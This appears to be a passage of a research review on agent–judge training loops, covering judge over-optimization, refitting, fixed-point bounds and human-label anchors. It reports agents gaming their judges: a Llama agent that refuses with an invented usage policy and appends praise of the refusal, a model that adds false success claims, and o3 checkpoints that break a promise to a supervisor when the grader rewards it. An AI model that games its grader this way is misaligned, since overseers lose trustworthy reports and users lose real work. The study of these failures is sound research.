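Zhou told the Qwen3-4B judge to solve each problem itself before scoring and to reject the answer if uncertain. On a set of 128 questions, it still accepted 71.9% of wrong answers. In another version, the judge had to write down its own answer before comparing the two, and could accept the agent's answer only if they matched. It then accepted 1.2% of wrong answers, although it could see the agent's answer in both versions.

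A judge that has committed to its own answer can accept a wrong one only by making the same mistake, whereas a judge that scores an answer can accept anything that looks right. If the judge's answer doesn't depend on the agent's, the share of wrong answers it accepts can't exceed its own error rate on those problems. Qwen3-4B solved 93% of the problems by itself, which puts the limit at about 7%. The actual share was lower because two wrong answers to a mathematics problem usually differ.

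The 71.9% is about ten times this limit. Zhou concludes that the agent's answer influenced the first judge, even though the judge was instructed to solve the problems independently. However, the second version changed two things at once. The judge had to write its answer first, and acceptance depended on whether the two answers matched instead of on the judge's score. The experiment shows that the combination works, but not how much each change contributed.

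Hiding the agent's answer until the judge had solved the problem worked equally well. The judge then accepted 97% of right answers and about 1% of wrong ones. When Zhou used this version as the reward, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers over three training runs. The new reward prevented the inflation, but the agent's accuracy at mathematics stayed about the same.

The method needs a judge that can solve the problem, and here the judge had a large advantage over the agent. The same model was right 93% of the time as a solver but only 21% of the time as the agent, which had to answer without reasoning.

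A programming experiment shows what happens without that advantage. Qwen3-1.7B wrote 16 programs for each problem, a judge picked the one it rated highest, and hidden tests checked whether that program worked. Having an 8-billion-parameter judge commit to its own solution first reduced the gap from 37.8 to 22.7 points. With a 1.7-billion-parameter judge, whose own solutions were mostly wrong, the gap rose from 58.8 to 63.7 points.

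Shared mistakes matter again if the judge is weak. Suppose it solves only 60% of the problems that the agent gets wrong, and its wrong answers match the agent's 60% of the time, as in Kim and colleagues' multiple-choice results. It would accept 24% of the agent's wrong answers. The method also needs answers that can be compared exactly, so it does not yet extend to essays or advice.

### When the gap stays small

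The largest gaps occurred under unusual conditions. The models had between 1.7 and 14 billion parameters, far fewer than frontier models have, and Zhou switched off the agent's reasoning to keep its accuracy low. When the agent could reason fully, it was right 76% to 88% of the time, and the gap was only about 9 to 13 points.

But a small gap doesn't mean the judge is good at spotting mistakes. In one test with full reasoning, the judge accepted 54% of wrong answers after training. The gap was only 8.6 points because just 16% of the answers were wrong.

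Reasoning did not keep the gap small on harder tasks. Qwen3-1.7B could reason in full on the programming problems, but only 30% of its programs passed the tests. The gap was 27.5 points before any training or selection against the judge. Zhou argues that the risk is greatest when an agent works near the limit of its ability. That would include frontier models on very hard problems, but the experiments did not test models of that size.

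Training against a fallible judge also doesn't always lead the agent to exploit it. Zhou repeated the mathematics experiment five times with Gemma-3-12B as both agent and judge. In three runs, the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted rose from 54% to between 75% and 82%. It did not rise in the other two.

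## What happens in experiments when agent and judge are trained on each other?

An agent can learn to exploit a judge that never changes. Retraining the judge on the agent's new outputs might remove the errors the agent exploits, or add new ones. Researchers need a measure of quality from outside the loop to tell which has happened, because the judge's scores tend to rise either way.

### A loop small enough to measure exactly

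Sarr (2026), in *A Tiny, Exact Lab for Judge-Policy Self-Play*, trained an agent and a judge, both small neural networks, on each other. Each output is a sequence of four tokens from a vocabulary of eight, so there are only 4,096 possible outputs, and each has a fixed true quality. Sarr could therefore compute the agent's expected quality exactly instead of estimating it from samples. Pretraining gives the judge a partly correct ranking of the outputs, and the loop then updates it on the agent's outputs.

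Across five runs with different random seeds, true quality jumped in the first round and then barely moved, while the judge's average score for the agent's outputs kept rising. By the third round, the agent gave nearly the same output every time. The judge was then learning from a very narrow set of outputs, and its ranking of all 4,096 outputs had become much less accurate.

Sarr also tried several changes to the loop. Judge alignment in the table is the rank correlation between the judge's scores and true quality. It is 1 if the judge ranks every output correctly and 0 if its ranking is unrelated to quality.

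| Judge | True quality | Judge alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Updated after every agent update | 1.59 | 0.45 |
| Frozen | 1.61 | 0.72 |
| Updated once per 10 agent updates | 1.91 | 0.67 |
| Updated once per 10, plus a small correction set | 1.98 | 0.72 |
| Panel of judges, scores averaged | 1.75 | 0.48 |
| Reset at intervals to its pretrained state | 1.77 | 0.72 |
| Co-trained with 10% true labels | 2.21 | 0.99 |

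Freezing the judge stopped it from getting worse but raised quality by only 0.02. Sarr argues that slower updates help because the judge drifts less. But the frozen judge does not drift at all, so the occasional updates themselves seem to help.

Alignment over all outputs is also a poor predictor of the agent's final quality. The frozen judge and the slowly updated judge with a correction set have almost the same alignment, yet their agents differ in quality by 0.37. This is probably because the agent moves towards the few outputs the judge ranks highest, and a judge that ranks thousands of outputs well can still overrate one of those few.

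The panel raised the average mainly by improving one run that had settled on a much worse output than the others. The best runs did no better with a panel than with a single judge.

Sarr tried several settings for most of the changes and reported the best, and five seeds are too few to draw firm conclusions from differences around 0.1. The gain from 10% true labels is much larger and shows that the agent could do much better than it did in the original loop. Sarr treats that result as an upper bound because the training uses true quality directly. The correction set also consists of true labels, for a random 5% of outputs, so both top results depend on information from outside the loop.

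### Accurate labels that arrive too late

Accurate labels do not always prevent the problem. Gauthier and colleagues traced it to agents that ignore their own effect on the next judge. In their account, the agent moves to outputs that the judge overrates. Refitting the judge corrects those scores, but by then the agent has moved to other outputs that the judge has not yet learned to score.

In the simplest simulation, an output is a list of 50 numbers. True quality peaks at 10 when the first three numbers are 2 and the other 47 are 0. The judge scores an output by a weighted sum of its numbers, so for each number it can reward only higher values or only lower values. The agent gradually moved the other 47 numbers further from 0, and true quality fell while the judge's score stayed high.

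Gauthier and colleagues also prove that an idealized version of this loop converges to a bad point. In each round, the agent moves straight to the best output for the current judge. If the judge's weights are w and large outputs carry a penalty of (β/2)|y|², that output is y = w/β. Refitting the judge to this one output can change the length of w but not turn it. The loop therefore stays on a single line, set by the judge's random starting weights, which almost certainly misses the peak.

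Let r be the size of the agent's output and U(r) its true quality. Apart from a tiny correction for weight decay, the loop settles where

βr² = U(r).

The left side is the judge's score for the agent's output, so that score is correct at the fixed point, which is the self-confirming pattern again. The proof shows that the agent always ends up beyond the best point on the line. With the simulation's settings and typical starting weights, the best output on the line has a quality of about 6.0, but the loop settles on one with a quality of about 3.9.

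A judge that can represent the peak does better. In another simulation, the judge was a neural network with two layers of 32 units each, and the standard loop again ended far from the optimum. Using 256 units per layer largely solved the problem, as did training the small judge on every label collected so far. Keeping only the latest 500 labels did not reliably help.

The evidence from language models is more limited. In each of 500 rounds, the agent, Llama-3.2-1B, wrote eight answers to a prompt, the judge picked one, and the agent was trained to imitate it. A frozen copy of the starting model supplied the preferences in place of people. Gauthier and colleagues compared this standard loop with two versions that accounted for the agent's effect on the judge. Another model compared the final agents' answers on 817 questions designed to elicit common falsehoods.

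One corrected version won 63.2% of the comparisons that did not end in a tie. Some of its advantage may come from extra information, because it used the labeller's preferences on all eight candidates when choosing an answer, while the standard loop used a label only for the chosen one. The other version estimated the correction from changes in the judge's own scores and won 54.6%, with 374 ties. Each version had only one training run. The comparison covered only the final agents, so it does not show whether quality in the standard loop ever fell.

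### Four rounds of fresh labels

An agent trained against a frozen judge usually over-optimizes. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes how true quality improves for a while and then often falls, while the judge's score keeps improving. Wolf and colleagues tested whether refitting the judge prevents this. In each of four rounds, they used a large "gold" reward model to label the latest agent's answers to 1,000 instructions, then fitted a new judge and trained the agent against it. They ran most versions of the experiment with eight seeds.

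Refitting the judge helped considerably. In the first round, the agent's score from the gold model fell below zero once the agent had moved far from its starting point. In the fourth round, it stayed positive at the same distance, and the judge's scores were much closer to the gold model's. But most of the improvement came within three rounds, and some over-optimization remained under every design.

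The best design pooled the labels from all rounds and restarted the agent from the same initial model each round. Pooling helped because it stops the judge from forgetting errors it has already corrected, much as it did in the simulations by Gauthier and colleagues.

Restarting mattered because an agent that had over-optimized rarely recovered. When Wolf and colleagues instead carried the latest agent over to the next round, its average gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth round. An agent that restarted each round, with judges trained on labels pooled in the same way, kept improving. The researchers attribute the difference to a loss of variety in the carried-over agent's answers. A better judge can do little to improve an agent that no longer produces better answers to reward. Sarr's agent had also lost variety by the third round.

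This experiment is the most encouraging of those that refit the judge, but its judge was refit to fresh labels from the gold model. The results therefore support refitting to outside labels, but provide little evidence about a judge that learns from its own scores or the agent's. The gold model was also only a stand-in for people.

### When the outside judge is fooled too

A stand-in can have its own weaknesses, and an agent can find them without training against it. This happened in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, where agents got higher grades from a stronger model if their judge reasoned before scoring.

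The stronger model was gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* used its scores, from 0 to 9, to train smaller judges, which then stayed frozen while agents trained against them. With judges that gave a score immediately, the scores gpt-oss-120b gave the agents rose and then fell, and larger judges only delayed the fall.

With judges that reasoned first, the scores from gpt-oss-120b kept rising, slowly at first and then steeply after about 700 to 1,000 training steps. The researchers read the outputs of an agent based on Llama-3.1-8B and found that it had stopped answering requests. When asked for 350 words on habits that lead to success, it refused and cited a usage policy it had invented for that request. It then added a line marking the end of the response, followed by a note praising the refusal. The researchers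 found the same strategy in all 100 outputs they inspected.

Even after the researchers rewrote gpt-oss-120b's instructions to target the trick, it still gave the refusals high scores. The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, which compares pairs of answers in the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, a public benchmark. There the agent beat the baseline model about 90% of the time, which put it ahead of Gemini 2.5. A developer who checked the agent with these two outside judges would have seen excellent results.

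The strategy worked less well on the benchmark's harder prompts, where the agent scored only 39%. Agents based on Qwen models also did less well on the benchmark. But another Llama agent, trained against a judge that compared pairs of answers, used similar tactics and scored 86% on the harder prompts.

The reasoning judges had learned from gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning as well as its scores. Reasoning judges trained without that written reasoning produced agents whose scores from gpt-oss-120b fell, as did the judges that did not reason. This may be because the small judges copied the larger model's blind spots along with its reasoning, so tricks that agents found against a small judge also worked on the larger model.

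Measuring agreement on fixed answers would not have revealed the difference. The 4-billion-parameter judge scored 85.9 with the reasoning data and 85.1 without it, on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement with gpt-oss-120b.

*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), a report by the Qwen Team on models that simulate software environments, describes a milder case of self-praise. The model had to predict what a program would return, and it learned to add claims that the operation had succeeded and every field was correct. In response, the team hid the model's reasoning from the judge and told the judge to require exact matches for predictable text. It also combined the judge's score (weighted 90%) with programmatic checks (10%), because praise cannot affect those checks.

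### Agents that follow the grader

High rewards don't show whether an agent has learned to follow the judge's preferences or its developers' wishes, because it would behave the same way whenever the two coincide. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, distinguished the two by changing what a model has learned about its grader, the automated process that scores its outputs.

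The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, used four checkpoints (saved versions) from a training run of OpenAI's o3. The run focused on capabilities and included no safety training. They trained two copies of each checkpoint on about 9,000 invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards double quotation marks in code and OpenAI's leadership wants single ones. The other copy's documents reverse the two preferences. If each copy then uses the style that the grader rewards in its documents, the model is following the grader's preference over the leadership's.

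On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, later checkpoints sided with the grader more strongly, whether it conflicted with the leadership, users or a fictional EU law. Conflicts that did not involve the grader, such as users against leadership, changed much less, so it is unlikely that later checkpoints were simply better at absorbing documents. The trend was clear on some tasks and mixed on others.

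Another experiment tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could finish its task only by using it. The table shows the share of runs in which the model broke its promise.

| What the documents say the grader rewards | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Finishing the task | 40% | 87% |
| Honesty | 24% | 9% |

In both rows, the documents attribute the opposite preference to OpenAI's leadership. The late checkpoint broke its promise about as often before it had seen any documents as it did in the 87% case, so the striking change is the drop to 9%. The checkpoint mostly kept its word when its documents tied reward to honesty, even though they also described a leadership that wanted the task finished. This honesty might not last where the model has no reason to expect a reward for it, so an honesty test is hard to interpret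 if the model can tell that it is being graded.

Højmark and colleagues first tried the method on open models that they had trained to please a known party, and it nearly always identified the right party. The exception was a model trained to please users, which appeared to lean slightly towards the grader on three of four sets of tasks. The study also did not compare fixed graders with retrained ones, so it cannot show whether co-training strengthens the tendency.

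Training that rewards cheating seems to strengthen a model's tendency to adopt the style its grader prefers. A version of gpt-oss-120b trained to exploit flaws in coding tests shifted towards that style by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. For Kimi K2.5, another open model, the average shift was 15 points with such training and 2 without it.

### A judge that did not overpay

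In at least one careful experiment, the agent did not learn to exploit its judge. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B on mathematics problems using a judge built by their company, FuturixAI. The judge estimates the probability that the final answer is correct, without seeing the official solution. They calibrated it on 1,024 labelled answers from four other models, so that answers scored at 0.8 would be right about 80% of the time, and then froze it.

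Across 100 training steps and 25,600 answers, the judge's average reward stayed between 0.04 and 0.06 below the agent's true accuracy, and the gap did not grow.

The agent's accuracy on 500 test problems also rose, from 72.2% to 76.8%, almost the same as the 76.9% it reached when the reward came from the answer key. Random rewards raised accuracy to only 72.8%, so most of the gain came from the judge's scores.

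Freezing the judge cannot explain the good result, because the agents that invented usage policies also had a frozen judge. Calibrated probabilities are a more natural explanation, but a control run suggests they are not the full explanation. The control judge used the same underlying model and labels, and took its score from the model's ordinary next-token probabilities. It was about half as well calibrated, yet its average reward also stayed below true accuracy, by 0.09 to 0.13.

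Both runs shared three other advantages. The judge had about 15 times as many parameters as the agent. Every problem had a definite answer that the judge could try to work out, so style mattered less than it does in an essay. Training was also short, whereas the invented policies took hold only after the agent had produced at least 700,000 answers, nearly 30 times as many as in this experiment. But short runs are not always safe. Zhou's agent inflated its judge's acceptance rate within about 1,000 answers, on mathematics problems and with a judge no larger than itself. That comparison makes the judge's greater ability the most likely explanation, although no experiment has varied that ability alone.

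Agnihotri and Kapoor also trained the agent on only the 1,758 problems it mostly failed, with a reward that gave partial credit for correct steps. The judge's margin of safety disappeared, as it gave answers an average 0.28 probability of being correct when only 17% were. The agent did not exploit this overconfidence during the 50 steps of training, and the share of wrong answers the judge accepted stayed at 9% to 10%. Test accuracy reached 74.1%, compared with 75.3% for training with the answer key, but this difference is too small to be conclusive with one seed each.

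The calibration labels came from problems of mixed difficulty, and the calibration did not carry over to a set on which 83% of answers were wrong. The researchers propose recalibrating the judge on about a hundred labelled answers to hard problems, but they have not yet tried this.

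## What would tie the fixed point to what humans want?

The loops that ended closest to the truth all used a signal from outside the loop, such as an answer key, labels from a stronger model or a share of true scores. A short inequality involving two numbers shows what such a signal has to achieve. A developer can estimate one number by watching the loop, but estimating the other requires evidence about what humans want.

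### How far the fixed point can lie from the target

Suppose the judge's update T is a contraction with factor q, and call its fixed point r̂. Now imagine starting the loop at the human target r* and running one round. A perfectly faithful loop would leave the judge where it was. If the round moves it by at most δ, then

distance between r̂ and r* ≤ δ / (1 − q).

The proof takes two lines. Write d for distance. Because T leaves r̂ unchanged, d(r̂, r*) equals d(T(r̂), r*), and going through T(r*) can only make the path longer:

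d(r̂, r*) ≤ d(T(r̂), T(r*)) + d(T(r*), r*) ≤ q·d(r̂, r*) + δ.

Subtracting q·d(r̂, r*) from both sides and dividing by 1 − q gives the bound.

*Deep Neural Networks as Iterated Function Systems and a Generalization Bound* (Vacher, 2026) states this result for contractions in general and describes it as the key to fractal image compression, which stores a picture as a set of contracting maps. If applying the maps once barely changes the picture, their fixed point must closely resemble it.

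With q = 0.9 and δ = 0.05, the fixed point can be up to 0.5 from the target because errors accumulate over the rounds. The first round moves the judge by at most 0.05, the second by at most 0.045, the third by at most 0.0405, and so on, for a total of at most 0.5. A developer who checked only one round would see at most a tenth of the possible error.

The bound is sometimes exact. Take the loop T(r) = 0.5r + 3 with a human target of 10. One round moves 10 to 8, so δ is 2 and the bound is 2/(1 − 0.5) = 4. The loop settles at 6, which is 4 away from the target. A similar argument gives a lower limit: if one round moves the target by exactly δ, the fixed point is at least δ/(1 + q) away from it. So if a round moves the target at all, the loop cannot settle there.

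The loop's history contains evidence about q. If the judge changes by 0.20 in one round and 0.18 in the next, q is probably about 0.9, although a proof has to cover every pair of starting points. The history contains no evidence about δ, because r* never appears in it. The loop could produce the same sequence of judges whether people wanted 6, 10 or 100.

A small δ is not enough either. A frozen judge has a δ of 0, because it would stay at the human target if it started there. But its q is 1, so the bound divides by zero, and the judge can be wrong by any amount.

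Since nobody has r*, a developer needs a stand-in. Vacher faces the same problem with generative models, where the true data distribution is unknown, and uses a sample of real data instead. The corresponding step here is to fit a judge h to a set of trusted human labels, run one full round of the loop from h, and measure how far it moves:

d(r̂, r*) ≤ d(T(h), h) / (1 − q) + d(h, r*).

Suppose q is 0.5, the round moves h by 0.02, and h is within 0.03 of the target. The fixed point is then within 0.02/(1 − 0.5) = 0.04 of h, and so within 0.07 of the target. Both the 0.04 and the 0.03 depend on the human labels, and the 0.03 also depends on how well those labels represent what people want.

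### What the judge's error costs the agent

The judge's errors affect people through what the agent does. If the judge errs by at most e on every output, an agent that maximizes the judge's score does at most 2e worse than the best possible agent. *Offline Policy Evaluation and Optimization under Confounding* (2022) proves this for decision rules evaluated from past records, and the same argument applies here.

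The judge can underrate the best agent by at most e, and the chosen agent's score is at least as high as the best agent's score. The judge can overrate the chosen agent by at most another e, so its true value is at most 2e below the best. For example, suppose two answers are worth 0.80 and 0.71, and e is 0.05. The judge might score them 0.75 and 0.76. The agent then gives the second answer and loses 0.09, just under the limit of 0.10.

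Combining the two bounds gives a maximum loss of 2δ/(1 − q), provided that distance means the largest error on any output. With q = 0.9 and δ = 0.05, the maximum is 1, which rules out nothing if answers are worth between 0 and 1. With q = 0.5 and the same δ, it is 0.2. To guarantee a loss of at most 0.1 when q is 0.9, one round starting from the target must move the judge by at most 0.005.

These limits can be far too pessimistic. A judge that overrates every answer to a prompt by 0.3 has a large error, but it still ranks the answers correctly, so the error doesn't make the agent's answers worse. Errors do that only when they differ between answers.

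### Why a small average error is not enough

Developers usually measure a judge's average accuracy on held-out comparisons, but the bounds use its largest error on any output, which can be much larger than its average error. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a review of the method's statistical foundations, explains that a judge that is accurate on average over the observed comparisons can still cause a large loss, because training concentrates the agent on the outputs where the judge is most wrong.

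Suppose a reference model gives 10,000 answers equally often. All but one are worth 0.5, and the judge scores them correctly. The remaining answer is worthless, but the judge scores it 1. The judge's average error is 0.0001, which almost any test would miss. The agent then trains against this judge with a penalty of strength λ for drifting from the reference model. It gives the worthless answer 1.5% of the time at λ = 0.1, 69% at λ = 0.05, and over 99.9% at λ = 0.03.

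A strong penalty makes the judge's average error more informative. If scores lie between 0 and 1, training multiplies the probability of any answer by at most exp(1/λ), so it multiplies the judge's average error by at most the same factor. That factor is about 2.7 at λ = 1 but about 22,000 at λ = 0.1. The drawback is that a strong penalty keeps the agent close to the reference model, whatever the judge has learned.

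*Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) includes a separate term in its error bound for the mismatch between the outputs the judge trained on and those the agent produces, alongside terms for the limited number of prompts and answers. More preference data can improve the judge's fit to its training outputs, but reducing the mismatch takes data closer to the agent's outputs. The paper does not derive how many labels each purpose needs.

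Old labels can help tie the judge to what humans want. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows that a judge fitted to the starting model's answers is an inconsistent estimate for the updated agent, meaning that even unlimited labels of that kind would not remove the error. The remedy is to refit the judge at intervals with weighted labels, so that if the current agent gives an answer five times as often as the starting model did, its label counts five times as much. This clearly improved on standard methods in summarization and chatbot tasks. But reweighting cannot make up for missing labels, and it requires knowing how likely the starting model was to give each labelled answer.

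The review describes a more cautious approach, which subtracts more from a score the more uncertain the judge is. This is the exploration bonus with its sign reversed, so it discourages the agent from giving answers the judge is uncertain about. A developer could reasonably use the bonus when collecting labels and the deduction when training the agent for release. Using only the deduction would make underrated answers even less likely to get a label.

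### When retraining keeps the human part of the signal

In a model analysed by Hardt, it is possible to calculate the fixed point exactly. The average outcome for an item x is

s(x) + β(x)·f(x),

where f(x) is the model's current prediction. The stable signal s(x) is the part of the outcome that does not depend on the model, and β(x) is the strength of the model's influence. In an agent–judge loop, s(x) could be the labellers' own opinion of an answer, and β(x) could measure how far the judge's current score sways them.

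Retraining with squared error sets the next prediction to the average outcome, so f becomes s + βf. If β lies between −1 and 1, the predictions converge to

s(x) / (1 − β(x)).

When β is the same for every item, this multiplies every s(x) by the same positive number. The predictions may be much too high, but they rank the items in the same order as the stable signal s. An agent that gives the highest-scoring answer therefore does as well as it would using s directly, even if the model's influence accounts for most of each outcome. In Hardt's example, a click depends 90% on how a platform ranks an item and 10% on the item's quality. Retraining still converges to the item's quality, but slowly. Each round removes a tenth of the remaining error, so removing 90% of the initial error takes about 22 rounds.

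If β differs between answers, it can reverse their ranking. Suppose one answer has s = 1 and β = 0.2, perhaps because labellers can easily check it. Another has s = 0.5 and β = 0.8, perhaps because it is technical and labellers defer to the score they see. The fixed point is 1/0.8 = 1.25 for the first and 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 for the second. The judge converges smoothly to scores that rate the worse answer twice as high as the better one.

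A penalty of strength k on large scores can help. It divides each round's new prediction by 1 + k, so the fixed point becomes s/(1 + k − β). This is the penalty behind Hardt's convergence result for strong positive feedback, which needs only 1 + k to exceed β. The formula also implies that a larger k makes differences in β matter less. With k = 1, the two answers get 0.56 and 0.42, which is the right order, and any k above 0.4 would also order them correctly. Choosing k in advance requires some idea of how much β differs between answers.

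A developer can calculate that influence from two consecutive updates. Suppose the judge's score for an answer goes from 1 to 1.3 to 1.54. The changes are 0.3 and 0.24, so β is 0.24/0.3 = 0.8, and s is 1.3 − 0.8 × 1 = 0.5. In this model, the developer can recover the labellers' own opinion without waiting for convergence. The calculation assumes that noise is negligible and that s and β stay constant. Hardt shows that if they change between rounds, the ratio of successive changes no longer gives β.

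If s = 0 and β = 1 everywhere, each round returns the judge unchanged, so every judge is a fixed point. If β = 1 and s is positive, each answer's score rises by its s every round, so there is no fixed point. After enough rounds, these increases outweigh the starting scores and the ranking matches s. Unlike the uneven loop, which converged to the wrong ranking, this loop eventually ranks answers correctly without converging.

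Even in the favourable cases, s can include labellers' biases. If labellers always add 0.3 for a long answer, regardless of the judge's score, that 0.3 is part of the stable signal and retraining preserves it. Hardt's results identify which part of the outcome survives repeated retraining, but whether that part is what people want depends, again, on δ.

Hardt applies the same idea to language models that train on a mixture of real text and text from the previous model. If 10% of the data is real in each round, the distance from the real distribution shrinks by 10% per round toward zero. Progress is drastically slower if the developer keeps all the old data and adds 10% real and 90% generated text to the pool each round. Halving the error then takes about 1,000 times as many rounds as have already passed. In both cases the model converges to the real distribution, because in this idealized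 setting it matches the distribution of its training data exactly and the generated text adds no new bias.

### Reference data and a single equilibrium

Generated data pushes a model in a particular direction once someone selects which outputs it trains on. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, study a loop in which users make that selection. In each round, the model generates several candidates and users pick one, choosing each with probability proportional to exp(τ × reward). A larger τ means more decisive choices. The next model trains on a mixture of chosen outputs (share η) and fixed reference data (share 1 − η). The users' preferences also drift towards the new model's average output, which is a separate problem for anyone who treats their choices as evidence of what they want.

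Without reference data, each item has its own equilibrium, in which the model produces only that item and users' preferences have shifted to match it. Wei and colleagues prove that the loop converges to an item's equilibrium if the model and the users start close enough to it and no other item has the same features. Users approve of the result at every equilibrium, so their approval cannot show which one would have been better.

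Enough reference data leaves a single equilibrium that the loop approaches from any start. The proof shows that the update is a contraction if

η(L_p + 2L_w) < 1, where L_p = 2e^(2τ)(2 + e^(2τ)) and L_w = 2τe^(4τ).

L_p limits how strongly a change in the model's outputs affects the chosen data, and L_w does the same for a change in preferences. At τ = 1, L_p is about 139 and L_w is about 109, so η must be below 1/357, or 0.28%, which means more than 99.7% of the training data would have to be reference data.

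*When and How Human Curation Backfires* (2026) proves a similar result for two interacting models. If the share of real data exceeds a threshold, the joint update is a contraction and a stable point exists. In both papers, reference data lowers q, and the contraction argument alone does not show that the stable point is good.

Wei and colleagues tested their loop on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. In each round, an image generator produced 10,000 candidates, simulated users selected from them, and the generator trained on 5,000 images. Without reference data, when the users initially preferred aeroplanes, the share of aeroplanes rose from about 10% to over 95% in 20 rounds. When they initially preferred cats, cats came to dominate instead. With 90% reference data, drawn evenly from the ten classes, the mix of classes in the output stayed close to uniform for both initial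 preferences.

The theorem does not cover these runs. They used τ = 5, for which the condition requires η to be below about one in ten billion, but the runs with reference data had η = 0.1. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and it is clearly too strict. When users choose at random, any fixed share of reference data makes the loop converge, but as τ approaches 0 and choices become almost random, the condition still requires a share of more than 83%.

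The runs were also too short to show where users' preferences end up. Preferences moved only 1% of the way towards the model's output in each round, so after 20 rounds they still kept 82% of their starting value. The experiment supports the claim that reference data can hold the model's outputs in place, but it provides much less evidence about the joint equilibrium of model and users.

In a further experiment, Wei and colleagues used the reference data to control the output. They wanted frogs, horses, ships and trucks each to make up at least 8% of it, although users initially preferred aeroplanes and images of the four protected classes cost 25 to 30 times as much as images of aeroplanes or cars. They compared evenly mixed reference data with the cheapest mixture that satisfied a worst-case version of the requirement.

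| Reference data | Share of training data | Frogs | Horses | Ships | Trucks | Cost per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even mixture | 50% | 6.7% | 7.7% | 5.9% | 6.7% | 41,000 |
| Even mixture | 80% | 11.2% | 11.3% | 9.7% | 10.5% | 65,600 |
| Designed mixture | 33% | 8.4% | 11.3% | 8.8% | 9.2% | 44,043 |

The designed mixture met the target at about two-thirds of the cost of the even mixture that also met it. The worst-case rule assumes that users never choose a protected class, so the reference data alone must supply the full 8% for each. Because reference data is a third of the training data, the four protected classes make up about 97% of the reference images. The equilibrium followed this deliberately lopsided reference data, as intended, but it would follow accidentally lopsided data just as closely.

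### A filter leads to its own centre

Some developers have no reference data to mix in but do have a verifier, a person or model that accepts or rejects each generated example. In such a loop, the current model generates data, the verifier discards examples too far from what it expects, and the next model trains on the rest. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proves where this loop ends up in linear regression, which fits an outcome as a weighted sum of inputs.

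Without the verifier, retraining on unlimited generated data returns the same model. This is the case where every judge is a fixed point. Filtering makes the update a contraction, and if the number of accepted examples grows without limit, the model converges to the centre of the verifier's plausible range. A stricter verifier speeds up convergence but does not change the point the model converges to.

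This happens even when the truth lies well inside the range that the verifier accepts. Suppose the true value is 10 and the verifier accepts anything between 7 and 11, a range centred on 9. The first model's values average 10, with a standard deviation of 1. The verifier rejects values more than 1 above that average, but only those more than 3 below it. The accepted values therefore average 9.72, and the next model learns that average. Further rounds give 9.53 and 9.40, and the average approaches 9, where the verifier rejects equally on both sides.

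A poor model benefits from the same verifier. One that starts at 6 moves to 7.53, 8.02 and 8.30, and its error falls from 4 towards 1. A model that starts at 10.4 moves to 9.94 in the first round, slightly past the truth but much closer to it, and then declines to 9.68 and eventually 9. A developer who stopped testing after the first round would see that both models had improved and would miss the second one's decline. Yi and colleagues predict that, in general, a slightly biased verifier can produce early gains that level off or reverse, while a strongly biased one makes the model worse.

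In their 60-round simulation, the estimate converged to a biased verifier's centre instead of the true parameter, as the theorem predicts. They also trained an image generator on 500 handwritten digits and then retrained it on its own images, keeping only the 10% that a verifier ranked highest for each digit. They measured quality by Fréchet inception distance, which compares generated images with real ones; lower is better. Quality collapsed without filtering, but after 40 rounds the best filtered model scored 21.17, close to the 17.56 of a generator trained on all 60,000 real images.

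The strongest verifier had trained on those 60,000 images, so the filter passed on information from far more real data than the generator had seen. With verifiers trained on fewer real images, performance plateaued early or declined. In a third experiment, a small language model wrote news summaries, and the filter kept the 12.5% that shared the most words with the dataset's reference summaries. Scores rose over several rounds and then levelled off, while retraining without the filter brought no clear gain. This filter was an anchor in the full sense because it used a fixed set of correct answers in every round.

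The theorem assumes a single true parameter and a convenient arrangement of the inputs. Yi and colleagues acknowledge that for natural language there may be no single true model to converge to. That limits how literally the result applies to an agent and its judge, but the mechanism operates whenever a filter rejects more on one side of the model's output than on the other.

### An anchor with no human data in it

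An anchor can also stabilize a loop without containing any information about people. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) describes a programming agent, developed at JPMorgan Chase, that revises its own tools and instructions while the underlying language model stays frozen. One component judges short strategy instructions, such as hints added to the agent's prompt, by learning a score for each from comparisons of the agent's own recent results.

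Two safeguards are meant to stop this judge from drifting. Each update pulls the scores towards a fixed anchor, and a statistical gate rejects an update if the resulting preferences differ too much from the anchor's. The anchor is meant to represent real preferences, but the programming runs had no held-out set of human preferences, so it defaulted to a score of zero for every instruction. Sengupta notes that the anchor therefore prevented drift from neutrality, not from human preferences. The component's convergence remains a conjecture.

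With one base model, the whole system solved 28 of 52 programming tasks, compared with 24 for a control version. With another, it solved 34, compared with 29. Those gains come from many mechanisms together, including tests that the agent wrote and ran, so they are weak evidence about the anchor's effect.

Pulling the judge's scores towards zero can reduce q as much as pulling them towards human preferences, so the loop may settle just as reliably. But equal scores put every preference at 50%. Suppose people would prefer one instruction to another 90% of the time. An accurate judge would differ from the anchor by 40 percentage points on that pair. If most pairs were like this and the gate allowed an average difference of 10 points, it would reject the accurate judge and keep one whose preferences were mostly close to 50%.

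## How much human data is needed, and where should it be used?

Developers can use a human label in an agent–judge loop as an anchor or as part of an audit. To use it as an anchor, they fit the judge to it, which helps move the fixed point. To use it in an audit, they keep it out of training and compare it with the judge's verdict, which helps measure the judge–truth gap. The two uses need different numbers of labels, on different outputs, and one label can't serve both at once.

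### Why a training label cannot also be an audit label

Suppose people label 400 outputs and find that the judge wrongly accepts 60 of them. Refitting the judge to those labels could remove all 60 mistakes, perhaps because the judge has memorized the answers. The gap between the judge's verdicts and people's might still be as large as before on the agent's other outputs.

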